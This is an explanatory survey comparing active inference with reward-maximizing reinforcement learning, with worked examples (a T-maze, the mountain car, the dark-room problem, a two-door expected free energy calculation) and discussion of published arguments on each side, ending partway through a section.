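# Active inference and reward maximization as accounts of intelligent behavior

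## What do the two accounts say?

Active inference and reinforcement learning are two mathematical accounts of how an agent, such as an animal, robot or program, chooses its actions. In active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators, the agent has a probability model of its world and acts to minimize expected free energy, a score that is lower when the agent expects to reach preferred outcomes and gain information. In reinforcement learning, which belongs to the main tradition in artificial intelligence, the agent receives a number called the reward at each step and acts to maximize the expected total. Supporters of each account have offered it as both a general theory of intelligence and a way to build machines, and they disagree about how much the two differ.

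### An animal and two places to look

Suppose an animal is looking for food in a T-shaped maze. The food is equally likely to be at the end of the left arm or the right arm, and the animal does not know which. A cue elsewhere in the maze shows where the food is. In the version of this maze in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, an animal that enters an arm has to stay there, so it cannot correct a wrong guess. Suppose also that the animal has two moves.

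In the reward-maximization account, the animal gets a reward of 1 for food and 0 for anything else. It can expect 1/2 if it heads straight for an arm, and 1 if it first visits the cue and then enters the arm the cue indicates. So it visits the cue to get more food.

As an active inference agent, the same animal has no separate reward. It has a model in which the food is on the left or right, and a preference distribution that gives high probability to finding food. *Generalised free energy and active inference*, which uses the same maze, treats reward as just the log probability of an observation under such preferences. The cue shows which of the two equally likely sides has the food, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms). The animal visits the cue because it expects to learn where the food is, then enters the indicated arm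 because it expects to find food there, which is the outcome it prefers.

The behavior is the same under both descriptions. As the sums above show, a reward maximizer that keeps track of its uncertainty has every reason to check the cue. Active inference researchers often draw a sharper contrast. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* has a "purely goal directed" agent run straight for an arm, and *Making the Environment an Informative Place* points out that agents with no notion of their own uncertainty have no incentive to check the cue, and so miss the food half the time, at least until they learn by trial and error. These comparisons show the effect of representing uncertainty, and a different test would be needed to separate free energy from reward.

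### The vocabulary of reward

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard terms. The state is the condition of the world at a given moment, here the animal's position together with the location of the food. An action can change the state, perhaps with some randomness. An observation is what the agent perceives of the state, and it may leave things out: the animal sees where it stands and does not see the food. The reward is a number for each step. The return adds these numbers up, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

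return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from then on, given how it will act. In the maze, food on the first move counts as 1 and food on the second move counts as γ. Gambling on an arm has an expected return of 1/2 and visiting the cue first has an expected return of γ, so visiting the cue first is better for any animal whose γ is above 1/2.

If the agent observes the whole state at every step, its problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of earlier history. The problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP) if the agent observes only part of the state, as in the T-maze. An agent in a POMDP does best to act on its belief state, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state given its past observations and actions. Beliefs then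 play the role that states play in an MDP, and an action that changes only beliefs has value if it leads to better decisions.

Murphy writes that solving this belief-state problem would also determine how much an agent should explore, but he calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable". Working systems use cruder methods, such as taking an occasional random action or adding a bonus for actions they have rarely tried. Some of the complaints that active inference researchers make about reinforcement learning apply more clearly to these shortcuts than to reward maximization itself.

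A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "cue, then left". A policy is a rule that picks each action according to the agent's current state or belief, such as "cue, then whichever arm it indicates". The plan "cue, then left" finds food half the time, no better than going left at once, while the policy finds it every time. An agent that compares fixed plans by expected reward alone therefore has no reason to visit the cue unless something else is added, such as credit for information. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) mostly uses "policy" for a sequence of actions ordered in time, which is a plan in the sense used here.

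### The claims for reward

An engineer can use this vocabulary, and maximize reward because it works, without committing to a view about minds. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a wider claim about what goals are in 2004. His reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues examine in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, is that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Whether this is true depends on what one counts as a goal, and Bowling and colleagues set out to find the exact conditions under which it holds.

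David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough" (2021). They proposed that we can understand an agent's intelligence and its abilities as a means of getting as much reward as possible from its environment. The abilities they meant were knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalization, imitation and general intelligence. In their view, nobody has to specify these one by one. A squirrel that maximizes its survival time has to find food and avoid predators, and it cannot do either well without perceiving and remembering. Social intelligence would arise in the same way in an environment that contains other agents, since the squirrel can treat them as part of its environment and learn how they behave.

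In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept this for knowledge, learning and imitation, but they reject the use of a single number for reward. An animal has to manage hunger, thirst, pain and its need for company over different timescales. It has to respond to pain immediately, but it can go hours or days without food. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum cannot select every reasonable trade-off, and that a single number cannot represent some preference orderings, such as one in which any gain in safety outranks any amount of food.

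This objection comes from within the reward tradition, since Vamplew and colleagues want several rewards rather than none. It does not obviously help active inference, because the expected free energy of a plan is also a single number. If strict rankings of that kind are essential to intelligence, both accounts have the same problem.

### Surprise and free energy

Active inference begins with a generative model, the agent's own probability model of how hidden states produce observations. In its simplest form, this is a joint probability, P(o,s) = P(o|s)P(s), where P(s) is the agent's belief about the state before it observes anything and P(o|s) is how likely each observation would be in each state. The model may be wrong about the world. For decisions over several steps, it must also cover how states change and how actions affect them, and *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019)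 defines it as a POMDP. So the two accounts share much of their formalism. In Sajid and colleagues' version, reward is just another kind of observation.

The surprise of an observation is −ln P(o), the negative log of its probability under the model. This is a technical term and doesn't imply a feeling of astonishment. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office, which is very surprising because it is very improbable. An observation with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 1/1000 has 6.9 nats. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, so it is high when many outcomes are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. The KL divergence of Q from P, written KL[Q‖P], is the average of ln Q − ln P under Q. It measures how far Q is from P, and it is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise.

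To work out the surprise of an observation, an agent would have to add up P(o,s) over every possible state. With thirty yes-or-no features there are already more than a billion states. Active inference borrows a way round this from statistics. The agent keeps an approximate belief Q(s) about the hidden state and computes the variational free energy:

F = E_Q[ln Q(s) − ln P(o,s)]

where E_Q means the average under Q. Since P(o,s) = P(s|o)P(o), this is the same as

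F = KL[Q(s)‖P(s|o)] − ln P(o) ≥ −ln P(o)

and the inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise. The gap between them is the distance from the agent's belief to the Bayesian posterior P(s|o), the belief it ought to have after the observation. Machine learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound".

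A hidden state with two values is enough to see how it works. The food is left or right, with prior probability 1/2 each. The animal catches a smell from the left, and its model gives that smell probability 0.8 if the food is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. The joint probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so P(o) = 0.5 and the surprise is 0.69 nats. By Bayes' rule the posterior probability of "left" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the animal ignores the smell and keeps its belief at one half, then

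F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.92

and the table gives the result for some other beliefs.

| Belief that the food is on the left | KL from the posterior | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

F is lowest at the correct posterior, where it equals the surprise. It is higher if the animal ignores the smell, and also if the animal becomes certain. The two increases are equal here only because of the numbers in this example.

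*Forced Friends*, a critique of Friston's principle, splits the formula for F differently, defining it as the KL divergence of Q(s) from the prior P(s) plus the average of −ln P(o|s) under Q. The first part measures how far the new belief has moved from the prior, and the second measures how badly the new belief accounts for the observation. At the correct posterior in the example, they are 0.19 and 0.50, which again add up to 0.69.

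No change of belief can take F below 0.69 here, because the animal has already smelled what it smelled. It has to act to make its future observations less surprising. But F can only be calculated for an observation that has been made, so active inference scores possible actions with a second quantity, expected free energy, which averages over the observations that the agent predicts. Expected free energy also takes account of the agent's preferences. Friston and colleagues describe these as outcomes that the agent expects to encounter, so going hungry counts as a surprise. This may reasonably seem odd to readers new to the field, because an animal in a famine can forecast hunger accurately and still prefer food. The distribution that encodes its preferences therefore has to be different from its forecast, even though the theory calls both of them beliefs.

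### Principle, method and objective

Three claims share the name of free energy, and the evidence that bears on one may have little to do with the others.

The free energy principle is the broadest claim in active inference. *A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* presents it as the claim that living systems keep their identity (that is, stay alive) by minimizing variational free energy under a model of their environment. Friston's own version covers any system that keeps its identity over time, but it claims only that such a system can be *described* as minimizing free energy, whatever is going on inside it. In a 2018 interview, he said that the principle, like Hamilton's principle in mechanics, cannot be falsified, and that one can only ask whether a given system conforms to it. *Forced Friends* rejects the comparison with Hamilton's principle. If Friston is right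 that his principle cannot be falsified, no maze experiment could count against it or count much in its favor.

Active inference is a method, a family of models in which perception, learning and action are all forms of inference. Smith, Friston and Whyte (2022), in *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data*, recommend it as a framework that researchers can adapt to any cognitive process. This adaptability makes it useful as a toolkit, and it also means that when one active inference model fits the data badly, the result is evidence against that model only.

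Expected free energy is an objective for choosing among plans, and it is the part of active inference that competes directly with expected return. Its relation to the free energy principle is less settled than the shared name suggests. *A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* calls active inference a corollary of the principle. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) more carefully derives the scheme for action from the assumption that agents select the actions they expect to minimize future free energy. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) identifies a further gap. If everything an agent does comes from minimizing variational free energy, its choice of plan should too, yet several of the leading methods compute expected free energy with search procedures that engineers added on top of inference.

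A roboticist can use expected free energy as an objective without having an opinion about what keeps a cell alive, and a biologist can accept the free energy principle but doubt that this objective follows from it. Reward maximization has comparable layers. "Reward is enough" is a thesis about intelligence, reinforcement learning is a family of methods, and expected return is an objective. A fair comparison is between two objectives or between two theses. Comparing Friston's principle with a single learning algorithm can make active inference look deeper than it is, and comparing one of its small simulations with everything reinforcement learning has achieved can make it look shallower.

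### Two questions

Sajid and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two accounts is in one sense false, since anyone can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference distribution, or the reverse. But they add that matching a distribution is different from maximizing a reward. Suppose an animal's preference distribution gives 0.8 to seeds and 0.2 to nuts. Translated into rewards, seeds are better by ln 4, or about 1.39, so a maximizer with a free choice eats seeds every time. On Sajid and colleagues' reading, an active inference agent would aim to find seeds about four times in five. If that is right, the same preferences can lead to different behavior.

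Other supposed differences look less solid. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a reward function that a designer specifies from outside with preferences that are part of the agent's model. Murphy, however, describes a reinforcement learning agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with its goal. An active inference agent must also get its preferences from a designer, from evolution or through learning.

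The other question is which account better defines goal-directed intelligence. Answering the question about substance would not settle this, because two theories might imply the same action in every situation and still differ on what a goal is or which systems have one. A principle that covers everything that persists needs a further condition to distinguish intelligent systems from the rest. The view that intelligence serves reward needs an explanation of where the reward comes from and why an agent pursuing it counts as pursuing a goal of its own.

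## Why do Friston and his collaborators say that reward is not fundamental?

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel set out to show that an agent can learn to reach a goal without any notion of reward, value or utility. They used the mountain car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning.

### The car that expected to reach the top

A car in a valley has to park at the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, because partway up the slope gravity pulls back as hard as the engine can push. The car must first move away from its goal, reversing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A reinforcement learning agent would typically receive a reward at the top, or a penalty for every step until it got there, and would discover the detour by trial and error.

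Friston and colleagues first specified a desired distribution over the car's position and velocity, a bell curve centered on the parking place. They then added artificial forces to the simulated valley and tuned them until the car, left to itself, roughly followed that distribution. The forces carried the car up the slope opposite the parking place, then over to it.

The researchers placed the agent in this environment with its actions switched off, so it could only observe and learn. In each of 16 trials, a random push displaced the car and the artificial forces brought it back. The researchers had given the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, so it only had to learn the parameters. By the end, its parameters roughly matched those of the controlled environment, which means it had come to expect a car in this valley to be carried to the top.

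For the test, the researchers removed the artificial forces, stopped the learning and let the agent act. The agent's model contained nothing about action and predicted only how position and velocity would change. Action reduced the difference between that prediction and what the agent sensed. At first the agent expected to be moving away from the goal, so action moved the car that way. The car then gathered speed, climbed the hill and kept applying a little force to avoid sliding back. It did the same against a simulated wind that the agent had no reason to expect.

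The agent received no reward signal in training or in the test. But the training seems to have served the same purpose, an objection Friston and colleagues raise themselves. They grant that one could say they had done "all the hard work" when they built the controlled environment. They reply that the desired states were in the researchers' minds, not the agent's, since the agent only had to improve its model of what it perceived.

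That is a fair description of this agent, but someone still had to find a way up the hill, and the researchers did so when they tuned the forces toward a target they had chosen. They were optimizing a policy against an objective, and the agent then learned from demonstrations of the result, so the natural comparison is with a reinforcement learning method that also learns from demonstrations. The experiment does show that an agent with sufficiently detailed expectations needs no reward signal when it acts. Friston and colleagues add that in nature there is no "desired" distribution, only the states that a kind of animal can frequent, and that evolution has already done the selecting.

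A later version of the demonstration is less radical, because the agent is given something very like reward at the start. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the agent in the mountain car is "supplied with a cost-function", which is a reward function with the sign reversed. It finds its goal almost immediately, without learning a value function, the running estimate of future return. The claim that agents can do without value functions is much easier to defend than the claim that they can do without reward.

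Friston extended the case to bodily movement in *What is optimal about motor control?* (2011). Many theories of movement include an inverse model, which works out the motor command for a desired movement, and a cost function, which ranks the possible movements. In the alternative described in *Embodied skillful performance*, a single generative model predicts the sensations the movement should cause, and prior beliefs replace the value function. With Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague, Friston made the same replacement for step-by-step decisions in *Active inference and agency: optimal control without cost functions* (2012). *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* gives a practical motive. A real agent has to infer the hidden states of the world, so it cannot know how its actions affect them. It has to choose its actions using some function of what it observes, and in active inference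 that function is variational free energy.

Four arguments run through this work and its successors, and they are not equally good.

### Reward is one more sensation

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward through a separate channel, which animals don't seem to have. Sugar on the tongue or warmth on the skin reaches an animal through the same senses as everything else. Friston and colleagues therefore treat rewards as sensory states that an agent visits often. In their view, the labels "reward" and "punishment" have meaning only when one agent teaches another, as an experimenter does with a subject.

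Sajid and colleagues add that whether a state is rewarding depends on the agent, not the environment. To show how awkward it is to treat reward as a property of the environment, they ask whether a program that controls a thermostat should get a positive reward only for turning on the heating in winter. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) says this matters to engineers because in reinforcement learning each environment has to provide its own reward signal, whereas an active inference agent brings its preferences to any environment.

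Most of this is right about animals, and a reinforcement learning researcher could accept it. The line between agent and environment is a modeling choice, and in Murphy's agent, which computes its own rewards, the line is already where Friston wants it. McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) suggest in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* that one could also translate in the other direction, recasting a reinforcement learning task as a built-in expectation of receiving reward signals.

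Reward can still have a special role in guiding behavior even if it doesn't arrive through a special channel. The taste of sugar and the sight of a wall are both sensations, but something in the animal has to make it work for the sugar and ignore the wall. In active inference, the preference distribution does this.

### Value describes where an agent tends to be

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves toward states of higher value, so value helps to cause behavior. Friston and colleagues argue instead that behavior determines value. They assume that an agent has settled into equilibrium with its environment, so the probability of a state equals the share of time the agent spends in it. They then compare their equation for action with the one from optimal control and conclude that value is negative free energy. On this account, valuable states are the unsurprising ones, where the agent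 usually is, so a value function summarizes the agent's habits and cannot explain them.

A simple case shows how close the two descriptions are. Suppose an agent drifts toward states with higher value V while random jolts of strength T push it around. In the long run, the probability that it is in state s is proportional to exp(V(s)/T). If T is 1, the agent visits a state about 7.4 times as often as one whose value is lower by 2. We can calculate the visit frequencies from the values, or the values from the visit frequencies up to an additive constant, but the formula doesn't establish which causes the other.

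An intervention can show whether value causes behavior. Changing the value estimates stored in a reinforcement learning system changes what the system does, so value is a cause of behavior there. Whether brains contain anything similar is an empirical question. *Motor control* (Mathis and Schneider, 2021) discusses a study that combined behavioral experiments and neural inactivation in macaques with computational models. The study mapped premotor and parietal areas onto a model of optimal feedback control, a theory on which the brain chooses movements that minimize a cost and corrects them as feedback comes in. This suggests that optimal control is still a productive guide to what those brain areas do, though it does not exclude active inference, whose supporters can rewrite a cost as a prior.

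The equilibrium assumption is also doubtful. A commuter may spend far more time in traffic than at concerts and still prefer concerts. McGregor and colleagues object to the underlying assumption of ergodicity, which means that a system's long-run record matches its typical behavior at any instant. They note that a person is unlikely to have exactly the same waking sensory state twice in a lifetime, although something like core body temperature may come closer to meeting the assumption. Even in the mountain-car demonstration, a desired distribution came first and the visits to the hilltop followed from it, since the car would have stayed in the valley without action.

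### A reward for states cannot pay for information

When the animal in the T-maze is at the cue and the food is on the left, the state of the world is the same whether or not the animal knows where the food is. A reward function that depends only on the state must therefore assign the same reward in both cases. But how much the animal can learn from the cue depends on what it already believes. A fully reliable cue gives 0.69 nats of information to an animal that thinks left and right are equally likely, about 0.33 nats to one that is already 90% sure, and none to one that knows where the food is.

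Expected free energy is a function of beliefs, so it can include this quantity. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) say in *The anatomy of choice* that exploration bonuses and expected utility both follow naturally from their formulation.

This is probably the best of the four arguments, but it is correct only about rewards of that form. The reward maximizer in the T-maze already values the cue because it leads to food, even though it gets no reward for information itself. A designer who wants an agent to value information for its own sake can make the reward depend on the agent's belief. Araya, Buffet and colleagues published an extension of the POMDP with such belief-dependent rewards in 2010, and *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) cites it.

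The 2009 agent would not have passed this test either. It minimized surprise, and for exploration the paper mainly suggested that an agent might sample its surroundings at random until it found something with low free energy. As McGregor and colleagues observe, minimizing surprise also minimizes information gain. The argument from information depends on the later theory, in which minimizing expected free energy explicitly favors learning.

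### One objective is simpler than two

A reinforcement learning agent that builds a model of its world has two objectives, to predict accurately and to collect reward. In *Active inference and learning*, Friston and colleagues say that action, perception and learning all minimize variational free energy. Through perception, the agent revises its predictions to fit its sensations, and it acts to bring about the sensations it predicts. If this single objective explains as much as the other two, that is a reason to prefer it.

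McGregor and colleagues imagine an agent that expects its arm to move to the left when the arm stays where it is. The agent could reduce the discrepancy by revising its expectation or by pushing harder. In ordinary language, the expectation is a prediction in the first case and an intention in the second. The difficulty is that a single principle has to determine which response occurs.

In the mountain-car model, the car's behavior depends on precision, a parameter for how confident the agent is in the motion it expects. Friston and colleagues gradually lowered it. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum to reach the top. At lower precision it shuttled around the bottom of the valley, and at the lowest it yielded to gravity. They compare this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease and propose that dopamine encodes precision, whereas the usual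 theory is that it encodes errors in predicting reward. But in this model an expectation works like a desire when precision is high and like a belief when precision is low, so the theory still needs a way to distinguish desires from beliefs.

McGregor and colleagues show that the distinction is easy to keep. Their simulated agent lives on a ring of 16 cells. It has a sensor that reads a chemical's level only as "high" or "low", and a motor that moves it one cell with probability 0.75. It has to combine readings over time, because two cells on opposite sides of the source give the same readings and only one is the target. The program uses the same free-energy formula for perception and action, but for perception it fits the agent's belief about its position, and for action it inserts a separate target distribution. The agent finds its position and heads for the target with little extra computation.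 Agents that ran 20 steps of inference between moves behaved much like those that ran 100, so accurate inference did not matter much for this task.

A simpler principle also doesn't guarantee a simpler program. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes active inference as working without explicit rewards or value functions, but adds that most practical agents need a world model, approximate inference about hidden states and often explicit planning.

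McGregor and colleagues raise the more basic objection that all of the agent's intelligence is in whatever produces its expectations, and that active inference explains little about where those expectations come from. Someone who wants to build a robot this way has to specify exactly what it should expect to experience.

### The dark room

The best-known objection to Friston's theory raises the same issue. If an agent acts to avoid surprise, why doesn't it find a dark, silent room and stay there? Friston and his collaborators report that friends and colleagues always raised this objection when they first heard the idea. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes the same objection in a passage quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, and concludes that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

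One objection is that an agent that minimizes surprise would stay in a dark room. The 2009 answer was that this is in one sense right, since it describes going to bed, but that the agent cannot stay there because it will eventually become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, and those states are surprising. This answer assumes what it needs to show, because an animal that can forecast its thirst would not be surprised by it.

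In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark gave the fuller answer that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this by distinguishing H[S], the entropy of an agent's states, from H[S|m], its long-run surprise given a model m. Natural selection and experience supply the model's prior beliefs, including an aversion to dehydration.

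To see how much this changes, suppose that the room always offers darkness and that the world outside offers four sights equally often. The entropy is 0 in the room and 1.39 nats outside, so an agent that minimized entropy alone would stay in. Now give two agents different models:

| Model | Probability of darkness | Probability of each sight | Average surprise in the room | Average surprise outside |
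|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.01 | 0.2475 | 4.61 | 1.40 |
| Bat-like | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.61 |

The first agent leaves and the second stays. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same contrast between humans, who do not expect to spend long periods in a dark room, and bats, which might.

So the theory does not predict that everyone will sit in the dark. A critic can reply that the human-like agent left because its model gave darkness a low probability, and whoever wrote the model chose that number. The explanation still works if one replaces "surprise" with "penalty" throughout. Like the preference for food in a famine, the number can't be an ordinary forecast. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) explicitly describes agents as maximizing the evidence for a model biased toward their preferences, which means that the goals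 are in the model's priors.

Friston's supporters can reply that any theory must assume evolution built in some goals, and that reward maximization has not explained hunger either. This seems fair, but it defends only the idea that priors are a good way to represent goals, and does not support the stronger claim that agents can do without anything like reward.

The 2012 answer also has a difficulty. Suppose a person's model gives darkness a probability of one third, for the nights, and divides the rest equally among sixteen daytime scenes. Each daytime scene then has a surprise of 3.18 nats, while darkness has a surprise of only 1.10. An agent that minimized its average surprise moment by moment would still stay in the dark, because darkness is the most probable observation. It would leave only if its model included expectations about sequences, such as that darkness does not last for days,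 or if it aimed to match the whole distribution.

Expected free energy provides another reason to leave a dark room. In an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, Friston says that creatures that minimize it act to "resolve uncertainty", and a familiar dark room has none. This reason holds only while there is something to learn outside. Once an agent knows its surroundings, the explanation for why it leaves depends on its preferences again. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* criticizes a related reply, on which agents leave because they optimistically expect information and utility outside. An agent that seeks out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about finding its characteristic states there.

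### The "era of experience"

The dispute has returned in arguments about how to build AI systems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that systems trained on human data are approaching a limit and that the next ones will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, a person's report of whether a cake tasted good is a better guide than an expert's judgment of the recipe in advance. A health assistant could use measurements of heart rate, sleep and activity as rewards.

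Silver and Sutton also want users to be able to steer such agents. They suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. Feedback from users would adjust this network over time. The reward function would therefore be learned, so it differs from the fixed external signal that active inference researchers often criticize.

Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, replies that this only moves the bottleneck from curating data to curating rewards. Wen, who works at IBM and thanks Friston for discussions, says that current AI systems have a "grounded-agency gap", meaning that they cannot form, adapt and pursue their own objectives as circumstances change. To close this gap, Wen proposes an agent that minimizes expected free energy and uses a large language model as its generative model.

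Wen's main example is a laboratory assistant told to complete an enzyme assay efficiently. An indicator turns yellow, showing that the sample has become acidic. A reward maximizer might add concentrated base at once and splash corrosive liquid. The active inference agent prefers to avoid spills and keep the enzyme intact. Measuring the pH and then adding base carefully has the lowest expected free energy, at 0.2, compared with 0.4 for asking a human and 0.6 for adding base immediately, so the agent measures first. These numbers are illustrative. Wen calls the paper conceptual and leaves the details of the calculation to later work.

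The comparison is uneven, because one agent was told only to be efficient and the other also had preferences about safety. A reward maximizer that was penalized for spills and uncertain about the pH would have the same reason to measure first. Wen objects that engineers who write penalties have to anticipate every failure. But someone also has to put "avoid spilling corrosive reagents" into the preference distribution, and this preference does not protect against hazards that nobody listed. Wen suggests setting the preferences to match users' intentions, which is close to the user-guided reward function that Silver and Sutton want.

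Wen still disagrees with Silver and Sutton about who should adjust the goals. Silver and Sutton keep the user involved, while Wen wants the agent to take over the process entirely. Wen acknowledges that agents that form their own objectives raise concerns about alignment with human values, and recommends deploying them in stages with careful monitoring. Wen also concedes that agents combining active inference with reinforcement learning have not matched pure reinforcement learning on very large problems such as Go or protein folding, and attributes this partly to decades of engineering that active inference has not had.

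*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* relies more on the argument from information. It criticizes a recent design for autonomous learning that uses generic reward maximizers to choose actions and represents uncertainty only as a single number. The paper argues that an agent needs an explicit probability distribution over the states of the world to judge how informative a future observation would be. However, a reward maximizer that acts on its belief state already has such a distribution.

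## How does an active inference agent choose what to do?

An active inference agent and a reward maximizer can have the same beliefs about the world but score their possible actions differently. The active inference agent scores each action by its expected free energy, G, and prefers the action with the lowest G. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version of the calculation for problems with a finite number of states, observations and actions. If the problem is small, a reader can follow the calculation by hand.

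A prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. The agent can wait, read a sign that shows where the prize is, or open one door, which ends the game. Its log preferences are +3 for winning, −6 for losing and 0 for anything else. The simulated player in Friston and colleagues' study has similar log preferences of 2 for a correct answer, −6 for a wrong answer and 0 for no feedback.

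### The agent's model

The model has four main parts, usually labeled A to D.

| Part | What it contains | In the two-door problem |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (A) | The probability of each observation in each state | How often the sign is right, and what the agent sees behind each door |
| Transitions (B) | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | The agent moves, and the prize stays where it is |
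| Preferences (C) | How strongly the agent wants each outcome | +3, −6 and 0 |
| Initial beliefs (D) | The probability of each state at the start | 0.5 for each door |

In the simplest demonstrations, a researcher writes all four. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023), for example, assumes that the agent already knows how its actions affect the world. The player in the 2025 study has to learn the part of the likelihood that links its choices to feedback, but knows everything else. The researchers set the preferences in both cases, although Sajid and colleagues also allow an agent to learn its preferences from the outcomes it reaches. The notation also varies. In 2025, Friston and colleagues write preferences as a lower-case c and use capital C for the prior over actions.

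Only the differences between log preferences matter, since adding 5 to all of them would not change the agent's choices. A difference of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. Its preference distribution therefore makes winning about 20 times as probable as any one neutral outcome, and about 8,000 times as probable as losing.

### One decision, step by step

The agent first updates its beliefs about the hidden state by minimizing variational free energy. In a problem this small, the result is the exact Bayesian posterior. The agent has observed nothing yet, so it still gives each door a probability of 0.5.

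The agent then lists its plans. If it looks one step ahead, it has four: open the left door, open the right door, wait, or read the sign. For each plan, it uses the transitions to predict the next state and the likelihood to predict what it would observe there. If it opens either door, it predicts a win or a loss with equal probability. If it waits, it predicts seeing nothing. If it reads the sign, it predicts "left" or "right" with equal probability.

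Next it scores each plan:

G = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain)

Opening a door blind has an expected log preference of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1.5. It also shows the agent where the prize was, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Its expected free energy, G, is therefore 1.5 − 0.693 = 0.807. Waiting brings neither preferred outcomes nor information. Reading a reliable sign gives the same information as opening a door, without the risk of losing.

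| Action | Expected log preference | Information gain | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | −1.5 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 11% |
| Open the right door | −1.5 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 11% |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26% |
| Read the sign | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 51% |

The last column comes from a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities:

P(plan) ∝ exp(−γG)

Here γ is a precision, the inverse of what Sajid and colleagues call the temperature. A higher precision makes the agent more decisive. The table uses γ = 1, and at γ = 4 the agent would read the sign 94% of the time. Some agents draw their action at random from these probabilities. Others take the most probable action, which here is to read the sign.

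The agent acts, observes the result and starts again. Suppose the sign shows "left". The agent is now certain where the prize is, so no action offers any more information. Opening the left door has a G of −3, waiting and rereading the sign each have a G of 0, and opening the right door has a G of 6. The agent opens the left door with probability 0.91 if it samples at γ = 1, and always does so if it takes the most probable action.

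In the standard scheme that Da Costa and colleagues describe for plans with several steps, the agent adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action. It takes the action with the largest total, then plans again after the next observation. In *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020), a plan's probability also depends on habit, a prior tendency to follow some plans more than others, and on the plan's variational free energy, which is lower for plans that fit what the agent has already observed. G is part of a plan's prior probability, so the agent in effect assumes that it will choose plans with low G, and this assumption needs its own justification.

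### Risk and ambiguity

Researchers often write G in another way:

G = KL[Q(o|a) ‖ C(o)] + E[H[P(o|s)]]

Q(o|a) is the agent's forecast of its observations after action a, and C(o) is its preference distribution over observations. The KL divergence between them is the *risk*, which is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. H is entropy. The second term is the *ambiguity*, which is how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state, averaged over the states it predicts.

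Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, prove that this is equal to the formula with information gain. Writing out the divergence and the entropy gives

G = E[ln Q(o|a) − ln C(o)] − E[ln P(o|s)]

and moving one term across gives

G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[ln P(o|s) − ln Q(o|a)]

By Bayes' rule, P(o|s)/Q(o|a) = Q(s|o,a)/Q(s|a). The right-hand ratio is the factor by which the observation changes the probability of the state. The last expectation is therefore the average of ln Q(s|o,a) − ln Q(s|a), which is the expected information gain. This step requires Q(s|o,a) to be the exact posterior, so the two formulas can give different scores if the agent updates its beliefs only approximately.

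The sum of risk and ambiguity also works for the two doors. Before reading the sign, the agent gives the two messages equal probability, so the risk is −0.693 plus a constant. The ambiguity is 0 because the sign is reliable. The constant comes from turning the log preferences into probabilities that add up to 1, and it is 3.139 if the possible observations are a win, a loss, nothing and the two messages. It can be left out because it adds the same amount to every action's score. The table omits it, which is why G can be negative there although a KL divergence never is.

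The advantage of the risk and ambiguity formula is easier to see if the sign is sometimes wrong. Suppose its message doesn't change, so rereading it doesn't help.

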